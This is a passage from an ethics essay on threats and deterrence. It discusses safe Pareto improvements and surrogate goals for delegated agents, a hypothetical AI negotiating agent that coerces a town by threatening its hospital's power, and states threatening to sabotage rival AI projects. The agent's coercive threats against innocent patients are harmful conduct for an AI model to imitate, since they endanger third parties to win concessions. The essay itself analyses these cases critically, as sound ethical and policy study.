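Another approach is to keep the threat but change what happens when it fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each lets a representative decide whether to send troops to claim the desert. If both send troops, the result is a devastating war. The countries don't know how their representatives will bargain and would rather not interfere.

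They can still agree on new instructions. Neither representative may use troops, but if both claim the desert, each must treat that outcome as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then have the same incentives as before, so they should bargain in the same way. If the bargaining fails, however, two unarmed delegations end up in the desert and no war follows.

| Outcome | Value to each country under the old instructions | Value the representatives now assign | Real value to each country now |
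|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country can end up worse off than before, however the representatives bargain, and both gain if they would otherwise have gone to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found many more such improvements in randomly generated games when players could also commit to paying each other.

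Clifton's agenda describes a related way to protect the target of a threat, which is to give an agent a surrogate goal. The agent's owner does not really value this goal, but the agent will make concessions to protect it. If the goal is slightly easier to threaten than the owner's real interests, a rational extortionist will threaten it instead, and nobody suffers if the extortionist carries out the threat.

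In Kavka's terms, these schemes keep the sincere disposition but remove the condition that acting on it would be wrong. They would be an excellent solution for N if its rival accepted them, but a government planning a surprise nuclear attack has no obvious reason to agree to a harmless substitute, or to honour one. Even between willing parties, the Center on Long-Term Risk worries that an agent may demand more once failure does less harm, as insured people sometimes take less care. The group plans to test, possibly in Payne's simulation, whether current models make commitments that would rule out such agreements.

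### A developer whose agent always follows through

Suppose a developer trains an agent to negotiate for clients and never to back down from a threat it has made. A power company uses it to collect a disputed bill from a town. The agent threatens to cut off the town's electricity, including the hospital's, and the town pays. The agent's threats work for all its other clients too, so it never has to carry one out.

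Like the leader who installs a retaliation machine, the developer doesn't intend to carry out any threat himself, so the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP) condemns him only if training the agent was wrong on some other ground. (If the agent can have intentions of its own, he is more like someone who trains missile crews to fire on command.)

The obvious ground is that the developer knowingly endangered the patients, whether or not the towns pay. Because the agent is software, the developer can also sell thousands of copies, which increases the danger. If one threat in a thousand fails and the copies make 10,000 threats, they will carry out about ten and very probably hurt someone.

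The training might also affect the agent's behaviour elsewhere. Kavka worried that a leader who had corrupted herself would be wicked in matters other than retaliation. The change in GPT-5.2 under a deadline shows how hard it is to predict a model's behaviour in one situation from its behaviour in another. Even if the risk were tiny, the patients could object, as Ramsey did about the babies on the bumpers, that the agent was using them to put pressure on somebody else.

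A developer with a better cause could defend himself as N's leader does, for example if his agent protects a hospital network from criminals who would exploit any agent that never punished them. If only a threat to innocent people would stop the criminals, and much worse harm would follow without it, Kavka would probably allow the training and a natural law theorist would not. Having software carry out the threat makes little difference to their disagreement. But the developer will seldom be in that position, because he can usually threaten something that belongs to the wrongdoer, or have each party put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement, and the same technology can make these milder threats credible too.

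### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States could also use threats to stop a rival from developing dangerous AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what states would do if a rival tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states could therefore threaten to sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks on the system's training and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

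Despite the name, the threat differs from N's in the way that matters most for Kavka. N's retaliation comes after the disaster and prevents nothing, whereas sabotage stops the project before the disaster happens. If a cyberattack ruined a few months of computing and hurt nobody, and the project endangered millions of people, most people would think the attack permissible. Intending it would then not be wrong under WIP, so a good and rational leader could intend the attack without difficulty, and the threat would raise no paradox.

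Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities. This would make a strike less deadly without weakening the threat, since the threat is to the computers. Reducing civilian deaths would weaken nuclear deterrence, however, if Grisez was right that the prospect of those deaths is what deters.

Carrying out the threat could still be wrong. A strike might kill technicians, hit a harmless project because of bad intelligence, or start a war. If bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country had a 2% chance of starting a war that would kill 100 million people, the strike would cause 2 million expected deaths. If the project might kill all eight billion people on Earth, the strike would be expected to save more lives than it took if it reduced that risk by more than one in 4,000. Nobody knows how to estimate the risk that precisely. If the project threatened only the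 balance of power, the strike would be very hard to justify. International law is another obstacle, because it normally allows self-defence only in response to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not one.

If the rival had already finished its system and copied it elsewhere, bombing the original data centre would only be revenge, and threatening to do so would raise Kavka's problem again.

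Critics doubt the arrangement would be stable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side would need to see enough of what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical solution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence, argues that projects with government support might become very hard to hack or sabotage. That would leave only the threat of a ballistic attack, creating "a dangerously unstable situation".

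This objection also weakens the moral case for the threat. A state can threaten something it would be right to carry out as long as a quiet cyberattack is enough to stop a project. As the projects become harder to sabotage, it has to threaten something closer to an act of war against a nuclear power. It might then conclude that carrying out the threat would be wrong but that only a sincere threat would stop the project, which would put it in much the same position as N.
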